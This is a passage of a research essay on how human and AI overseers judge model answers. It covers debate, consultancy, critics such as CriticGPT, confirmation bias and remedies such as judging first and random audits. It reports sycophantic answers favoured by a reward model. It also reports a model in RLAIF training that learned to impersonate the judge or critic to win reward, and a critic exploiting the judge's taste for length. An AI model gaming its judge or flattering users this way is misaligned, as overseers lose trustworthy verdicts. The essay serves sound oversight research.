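Knowing which beliefs are false is harder still, and Sharma and colleagues' results suggest how much that knowledge would improve a judge's choices. For the hardest misconceptions, they had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. It picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The reward model did better when the conversation it scored included a request for truthful answers, but it still fell well short of the ideal judge.

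A penalty on all agreement would not require anyone to label beliefs, but it would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. People who label beliefs can make the same mistakes as raters. Labellers who believe in the 24-hour rule would mark it as true, so answers that repeat it would never be penalized. They might also mark as false a user's correct belief that there is no waiting period. Suppose the original model agreed with that user 70% of the time, and agreeing and disagreeing answers earned equal rewards. A penalty of 0.405 at a strength of 5 would then reduce the share of correct answers to 24%.

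## Debate when the judge already favours one side

Raters who like an answer have little reason to look for its flaws, and a model trained to please them has no incentive to point them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed creating that incentive through a game in which one debater's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's answer.

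"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. The first debater suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which is warmer. A judge who decided at this point might feel sure of Bali without having thought about passports. But the first debater then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Similarly, a rater who believes in the 24-hour rule wouldn't look up police advice after reading answer A, but a debater arguing for answer B could win by quoting it.

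### What the judge still has to do

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To explore how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple procedure, $H$. In the shortest debate about a question $q$, the first debater makes a statement $x$, the second replies with $y$, and $H(q,x,y)$ is 1 if the judge sides with the first debater. The first debater can be certain of winning if

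$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

A debater can win by making a statement that beats any reply the opponent could give. If the judge recognises sound objections, a false statement loses, because a good opponent will find the reply that exposes it. Longer debates can settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only small steps could get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes finding the best move in a long board game.

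The proof assumes a judge who checks those steps correctly. If the judge is so sure of $x$ that no reply could change their mind, then $H$ is 1 for every $y$, and a false statement wins as easily as a true one. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument would convince a judge who already believes the first debater's false statement. They point out that the opponent's argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In the missing-person case, the debater for answer B might argue that the first hours of a search matter most. A judge who thinks nearly everyone comes home by morning may not be persuaded.

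Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who adjusts once someone points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it, and a debater's best strategy would then be to exploit that bias. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition and say the threshold could vary by question.

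Debate can make up for a judge's weaker scrutiny of the answer they favour, because the opposing debater looks for its flaws. But it doesn't stop the judge from holding that answer to a lower standard, because the judge still decides how much each objection counts.

In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, debate corrected most of the judge's errors but left those for which the honest side had no reply that the judge could use. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. To refute that lie, the honest program needed to show a blank spot where an 8 would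 have ink, but the rules let it reveal only inked pixels.

### Does debate make people more accurate?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They answered again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, which they could question. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

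| Judges' general view | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges, but this was because consultancy made those judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judges' views was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.55, 95% interval 0.87 to 2.74).

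Carro and colleagues studied 507 people, using ten subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each person judged only one question, so judges could not learn from one debate to the next. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

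The change was statistically significant for debate but not for consultancy. This is weaker evidence of an advantage for debate than it may seem, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. The gap between the final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be chance in groups of this size.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, with no gain in accuracy, and from 58 to 68 after debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, on which lower is better and someone who always claims to be 50% sure gets 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

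Debate easily outperforms consultancy when the consultant is wrong half the time. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* notes that earlier positive results came especially from such comparisons, and from debates in which the debaters could bring up evidence that the judge lacked. Rahman and colleagues found that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would be more accurate than debate, but judges would still miss most of the consultant's errors.

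### Which judges change their minds?

A sceptic about COVID-19 policy can still be right about masks, and before getting any help, the sceptical judges were nearly as accurate as the mainstream ones. Comparing the two groups is therefore of little use for learning about people who start out wrong. The judges' first answers are more useful because they show which judges started out wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages published in both studies. They are counts of sessions for Rahman and colleagues, because each judge took part in several, and of people for Carro and colleagues.

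| | Began wrong and ended right | Began right and ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because fewer judges abandoned a correct answer. When an AI argued for something false, an opponent defended what the judge already believed. Debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy in either study.

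The consultancy figures combine two very different situations for a mistaken judge. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong answer the judge had already given, judges ended up right in only 17 of 90 sessions (19%). When the consultant argued for the truth against a mistaken judge, they ended up right in 62 of 83 (75%). Debate falls between the two, at 45%. An overseer who already agrees with an error is in the first situation, so a debate would be a large improvement. Rahman and colleagues didn't design the experiment for this comparison, but it is the best evidence so far that an opponent helps people catch errors they agree with.

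The same data allow a rough version of the first section's comparison between errors that fit the overseer's belief and errors that don't. Judges rejected 19% of the consultant's wrong answers when they initially agreed with it and 49% when they initially disagreed. They also accepted more of its correct answers when they agreed (90%, against 75%). In signal detection terms, correct and wrong answers were about 0.4 standard deviations apart for judges who agreed and 0.65 for those who disagreed, but there were too few sessions to establish that this difference is real. Most of the gap in detection therefore seems to come from judges needing less evidence to accept an answer they already favoured, though skipped checks could produce much the same figures. The judges who disagreed with a wrong consultant had also started with the right answer, and may have known more about the subject.

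In Rahman and colleagues' debates, judges finished with the right answer 85% of the time if they had begun right and 45% of the time if they had begun wrong. If they had gone by the arguments alone, their first answer shouldn't have affected their last one. But some of this gap doesn't come from judges weighing the objection unfairly. A claim that misleads people at first may also be one on which the false side has better arguments. And since the judges' first answers were right 63% of the time, giving those answers some weight was (c), correct use of a good prior belief.

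That defence is weaker for Carro and colleagues' judges, whose first answers were right only 41% of the time. An answer no better than a coin toss should carry no weight, but 35 of the 54 judges who were wrong at first kept their answer after reading an opponent's case against it. They couldn't have known how unreliable their first answers were, and people may be slow to take back an answer they have just committed to. Still, the most likely explanation is that many judges held the objection to a higher standard than the argument for their own side.

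Debate seems less likely to correct a judge's wrong answer when the judge is confident in it. With debate, judges in Rahman and colleagues' study corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence and 33% of those given with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among people who started out less sure, but the difference was small and not significant.

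### False beliefs that cover a whole subject

Carro and colleagues also asked people about each subject in general before asking the specific question. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people whose general belief was false, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those whose general belief was true. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

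Judges with the false general belief gained more from debate because they had more initial mistakes to correct. Among judges who first got the specific question wrong, debate corrected about a third in each group (13 of 36 with the false general belief and 6 of 18 with the true one).

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. If the debate about the 1970s ban had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should also have been more likely to accept that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because this group finished about as accurate as the group that answered the question debated. But the true difference between the two groups could plausibly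 be more than ten points in either direction. It is still possible that people give up one false claim after a debate but keep the belief behind it.

### Several judges

Majority voting is the first remedy Irving and colleagues suggest for judges who believe what they want to hear. Carro and colleagues tried it after the fact by forming 72 groups of three from 216 people who had read debates. Majority verdicts went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, they went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but they don't independently confirm the single-judge result, because the group and single-judge results share some participants.

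Confidence-weighted voting was the most accurate method in the study because judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Overall, 61% of judges were right, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Voting didn't solve the problem of shared beliefs. In the 36 groups where most members held the false general belief, weighted verdicts improved from 19.4% to 44.4% correct. The other 36 groups reached 86.1%.

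Discussion produced no measurable gain in accuracy. In one condition, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. In another, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the deliberation, but neither increase was significant.

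### Winning by style

A debater can also win over a judge who has no opinion to begin with. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. The judges knew only what the debaters told them. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: wordiness, jargon, logical fallacies, or placing certain information early to anchor the judge's view. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the researchers could measure persuasion separately from accuracy.

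The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four seemed to help by a similar amount, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but no single trick's effect was statistically significant. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

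Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone: adding jargon to an argument, for example, doesn't change what the reader believed beforehand. To study the effect of prior beliefs, experimenters have to choose or sort judges by them, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did. The 8.6 points show that an opponent's chance to reply doesn't cancel out every irrelevant influence on the judge, but because the study left out confirmation bias, they don't measure how a judge treats a favoured side. It is still unknown whether such tricks work better when they support something the judge already believes.

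Of the judges who correctly identified the manipulated side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the other judges. Warning judges about rhetoric might therefore help. However, the judges were asked about manipulation only after they had given their verdict, and people may be quicker to see tricks in an argument they have already rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, and it could mean that judges form an early opinion and stick to it. But there were only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two may just have been easier.

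### Debaters who know what the judge believes

Carro and colleagues didn't tell their debaters what the judges believed. A deployed model may well know what its judge believes, from earlier conversations or from the way a question is phrased. That knowledge could help an honest debater as well as a dishonest one. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between two people about theoretical computer science, in which a lay judge mistook the liar for the honest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this and so never corrected it. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

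Rahman and colleagues tested whether debaters exploit what they know about a judge. They had GPT-4o imitate each of their human judges, using that person's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could see the profile and 77.3% when they couldn't, so there was no sign of exploitation. But both debaters had the profile, and nobody had trained them to win. The AI judges also imitated people poorly, agreeing with the human verdict in 66% of debates, compared with 68% for GPT-4o without any profile.

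*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on which side debaters choose to defend. The researchers first recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge who was likely to take the opposite view and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side over their own. They were more persuasive when they defended their own, but the judge in those debates was an AI model told to be objective, so pandering had little chance to work.

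A judge's existing belief could stop a debate from happening at all. In Irving and colleagues' proposed game, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. If both expect the judge to reject the truth, both do best to give the answer the judge already believes, and neither challenges it. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues assigned opposite answers to the debaters, so this couldn't occur in their experiments. Assigning sides ensures that each answer is challenged, but it also means rewarding one debater for defending a falsehood, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

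### Training debaters to win

The debaters in all three human studies followed instructions and had not been trained to persuade these judges. Training matters because through it a debater can find whatever weaknesses a judge has. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution.

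Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy on new problems fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before and the model maintained its accuracy. Its best accuracy with a critic was slightly higher, 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

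The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words made the contest more even again, but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions on the players, current models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge by default.

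Even with a word limit, the critic mostly stopped confirming correct solutions as training went on. Its instructions were to confirm them, and early on it often did, but conceding reduced its reward. A judge overseeing such a critic will hear an objection to nearly every answer, right or wrong. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected and has to rely on assessing the content of the objection, which is what a judge who favours one side does worst.

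Kenton and colleagues didn't give their judge any prior beliefs, and mathematics has clear right answers, so we can learn little from their experiment about debates over what a person already thinks. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges beliefs about each subject by describing them in the prompt. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Hearing both sides strengthened the false belief in the last two models, but they may only have been following the instruction to argue from an assigned point of view, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond.

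Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. The same model quickly learned to recognise correct solutions but improved only slowly at persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the model to learn from it.

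## Overseers who see the model's answer before they judge it

In most debate experiments, judges didn't know which of the two answers the model would have given if asked directly. In ordinary review, the overseer reads that answer before judging it and usually knows that the model is right more often than not. An overseer who had no opinion on the question can form one just by reading the answer, which then agrees with their view.

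Adopting the model's answer is often reasonable. Suppose an overseer is right 55% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the model is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 71% of the time. But an overseer who then tests the adopted answer by looking for support can become more confident in a wrong answer, because most wrong answers contain some true statements that a search will confirm. In the missing-person case, a rater with no view on waiting periods might look up the statement in answer A that most missing people come home by themselves. Finding that it is true makes the rater surer that the parent should wait, although it has no bearing on what the police require.

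This can begin before the overseer has seen any answer, because the overseer can guess what the model will claim. Recchia and colleagues call this early form an "implicit consultancy" effect.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 without using the web, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and exactly three of the four were right for each person.

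Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a detection rate of 38%. Given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers, so they introduced more errors than they removed.

Even the 38% figure overstates how often questioning the model exposed its errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one beforehand. In another 12, the questioning did not help. For example, some people had mixed up the two options, and others had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. They could do this because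 GPT-3.5, an old model, contradicted itself when people rephrased a question. A newer model that gave the same wrong answer consistently would give them much less evidence of its error.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which made them less inclined to follow the model. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's own answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other participants. Learning the answer of a source that is right 75% of the time justifies a factor of three. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong.

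However, the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73%, against 69% without them), and people who read them had Brier scores about 14% worse. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who did not read the arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was right three times in four. Deference can therefore improve calibration scores while letting errors through. Telling some people about a possible £6 bonus made no difference, though the bonus depended on whether an AI could profit from imitating their questions, not on their own accuracy.

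### Searching the web with an answer in mind

In the second experiment, people had more time and an independent source of evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a new estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

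After 20 minutes of searching, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. The research was still of some use, since people's confidence rose more when GPT-4's answer was correct.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. That is plausible, but GPT-4 may also have been wrong on questions where websites mislead people anyway. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same questions to people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer and checking whether their searches led them to the same mistakes. The instructions may also have contributed. Early participants who finished ahead of time had to spend the remaining minutes verifying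 claims in GPT-4's answer, which directed them to its reasoning and away from the alternative.

All participants recorded their screens, and the recordings could show whether they searched mainly for supporting evidence. The researchers used the two best performers' recordings to fine-tune GPT-4o to imitate their methods, but this didn't make the model more accurate.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as the 74% for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two scored 50% and 58%, worse than nearly all of them. Reading the model's answer seems to have pulled people's scores towards the model's own 75%, which would help weaker participants and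 hold back stronger ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only ten people and the researchers recruited them separately.

Some participants in the main experiment also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. They were 73% accurate, no better than without the list, and slightly worse in the first wave of participants. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 suggested checking the translation of the opening words, which were the same in both options. That could only confirm part of GPT-4's answer, not help anyone choose between the options, though GPT-4 did give higher priority to the two words that differed.

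These findings are mostly about how people search, so they aren't outdated just because GPT-4 is. But with better models, deferring to the model would be right more often, and the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to expose in 20 minutes.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer four-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. On both tasks, people with the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone.

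| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Expected if people answer what they know and copy the model otherwise | 75.6% | 72.0% |

After reanalysing the data, Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The last row of the table gives a rough estimate of the score this strategy would produce. People who know 43% of the exam answers and guess the others would score 57.2% alone. If they copied the model's direct answer instead of guessing, and its mistakes were unrelated to what they knew, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly the observed result.

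The reanalysis relied on conversation length. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. We would expect this pattern if people dealt quickly with questions they knew. But hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. On the reading task, conversation length made no difference. People there could ask the model for quotations and look them up in the story, which may be why they did somewhat better than the simple strategy predicts.

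Overseers using this strategy can't detect a mistake on a question whose answer they don't know. In the exam example, they would catch 43% of the model's errors, and the team would score 18 points higher than the model's direct answers. If the model were right 95% of the time, the lead would shrink to two points. If it also learned everything the overseers knew, they would add nothing, because they would copy its answer on every question it still got wrong.

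The original study was also small, and its conditions were unusually favourable. Each task had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each task for doing so well without the model. The others learned the correct answer after every question, which overseers rarely can. Participants thought it helped to ask the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, and one said this helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". Recchia and colleagues passed on this and other tips to the people who questioned GPT-3.5, but those people still did worse than the model alone.

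### Giving the overseer an objection

Reminding reviewers to be careful may not be enough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that reviewers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written, although people had written all of it. Their eye movements suggested that the extra time didn't make the review more thorough. An AI-written critique is more specific than a reminder, because it points to a possible flaw that the overseer had no reason to look for.

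Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People looked for flaws in summaries of long texts, either alone or with eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted to mislead readers. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. With the critiques, they also rated the model's own summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

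The critiques hardly changed how long people took, and people edited only 15% of the ones they used. They may have recognised good objections when they saw them, or just accepted what the model offered. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers saw the critiques and 73% when they didn't. So either reviewers weren't accepting critiques indiscriminately, or the critiques were about as reliable as reviewers' own objections. But because reviewers made more objections with the critiques, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

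Two years later OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that it caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent 50 minutes on each review. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments mainly filtered them, often deleting some but less often adding their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's and contained fewer invented bugs.

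One of their tests comes close to the case of a congenial error. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When other people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

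The comparison exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group. Some reviewers may also have accepted objections that were wrong. The test doesn't show whether a critique changes the mind of the person who approved the answer. Still, the test found serious problems in answers that a rater had found no fault with.

The catch rates from 2022 and 2024 are weak evidence about today's critics, which are far more capable. People took most of their objections from the model's critiques and seldom looked for others, and that pattern may last longer.

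### Checking the critique or trusting it

An overseer who stops trusting the answer may start trusting the critic instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Deferring to a good critic can still be an improvement. Suppose an overseer alone catches 40% of errors, the critic catches 70%, and they miss errors independently. An overseer who only follows the critic catches 70%, while one who also keeps checking as carefully as before catches 82%.

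Reviewers who see an AI's review first may not look beyond it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. They adopted 89% of the issues it raised and focused on the parts of the code it mentioned, possibly giving the rest less attention. The AI reviews saved no time and did little to help developers find the most serious problems.

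Reviewers fared better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings typically made when a defendant doesn't respond. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more by accepting its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. They may have done better because they checked separate requirements instead of judging a whole argument at once.

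An AI assistant's effect on human judgment can depend more on what it shows people than on its average accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check sentences written by Gemini models with help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. When its verdict was right, people were correct 71.3% of the time without help, 79.3% when they saw only its search results and quotations, and 86% when they also saw its reasoning and verdict. When its verdict was wrong, seeing only the search results and quotations did not reduce accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% without help), but also seeing the reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate.

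Showing people two full explanations for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. Once raters got better at the task, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on these sentences, and showing the AI's full explanation, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall. The fact-checker is more recent than CriticGPT, but the result depends on how people respond to a confident explanation, and a better model won't necessarily change that.

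The same problem occurs when the judge is an AI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In three of five pairings of models, judges gave better verdicts when they heard from the critic as well as the model that wrote the answer than when they heard from that model alone. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of debate.

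In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and its presence made the judge check less. In one pairing, 67–82% of correct verdicts showed signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself when there was no critic, but only 16–31% did when there was one. Elasky and colleagues say these judges treated the critic's view as testimony and summarised it instead of verifying it.

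Where the critic helped, judges kept checking, but their scores were within three points of the critic's own. A developer could therefore have done about as well by using the critic's verdicts directly. The models were recent, but the experiment had five pairings and no human judges, so we can't infer from it how often people would stop checking.

Researchers could test whether reviewers check critiques or defer to them by attaching sound and unsound objections to answers the reviewers already agree with. Reviewers who check would accept only the sound objections, while those who defer would accept both kinds. The test should also include wrong answers that the critic did not object to, because reviewers may take the lack of an objection as approval.

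A critic that applied the same 24-hour rule as the rater, for example, would not object to answer A. It might even criticise answer B for telling the parent to call too soon, and the rater would then seem to have a second opinion in favour of waiting.

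## Ways to make checking independent of agreement

If neither the overseer nor the critic sees anything wrong with an answer, a check has to come from something other than their doubts. Developers can change what overseers know when they form an opinion, which outputs they check, how they check them, or how their verdicts are combined. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from related problems, such as over-reliance on AI advice and searching X-rays for rare targets, so we know less about how they work on errors that the overseer already believes.

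### Judging before seeing the answer

Overseers can record their own answers before they see the model's. This keeps the model's answer from shaping their first opinion, and it lets developers see which outputs match what each overseer already thought.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements from three criminal cases and judge whether the defendants were likely to be guilty. A supposed AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment of the third contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment reached the verdict the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

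Most of that advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's mistake and could revise their verdict. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% for people who responded to the AI's assessment without judging first. Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict, but 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. In the two cases where the AI was right, 35% of the people who judged first got both verdicts right without its advice, compared with 63% of those who had already seen its assessments. Developers should therefore keep the first judgement as data, since revising it after seeing the AI's assessment may remove the advantage of judging first.

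Experts seem to hold on to their first judgements more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other 11 saw the AI's from the start. On findings about which radiologists seldom disagree, the eight who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66%, against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94%, against 96%). Both groups took about 190 seconds per image on average.

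However, the radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's, and the AI had agreed with only five of the judgements they changed. Judging first may protect people from the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't make them reconsider their own. The rater in the missing-person case would write "24 hours", see that answer A agreed and move on. The record helps with such errors only if developers act on it, for example by sending the output to someone who gave a different answer.

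A simpler precaution is to have strangers, rather than the prompt's author, judge the replies. The preference data gave only weak evidence that this reduces the reward for agreement, and it would help least with common beliefs such as the 24-hour rule. Strangers also know less about what the author needed.

### Auditing a random sample

Checking randomly chosen outputs is the most direct way to separate checking from agreement, because the overseer's opinion can't affect which ones get checked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in AI-generated research outputs, including randomly selected ones. They would record whether and how people reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and how long they took to surface. If companies also recorded what the reviewer believed beforehand, they could see whether reviewers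 miss more defects in outputs that match their beliefs.

Most human review at companies instead starts from what AI monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity per week, and that people review about 50 of them after further automated filtering. This may find problems efficiently, but it can't show how many the monitors missed.

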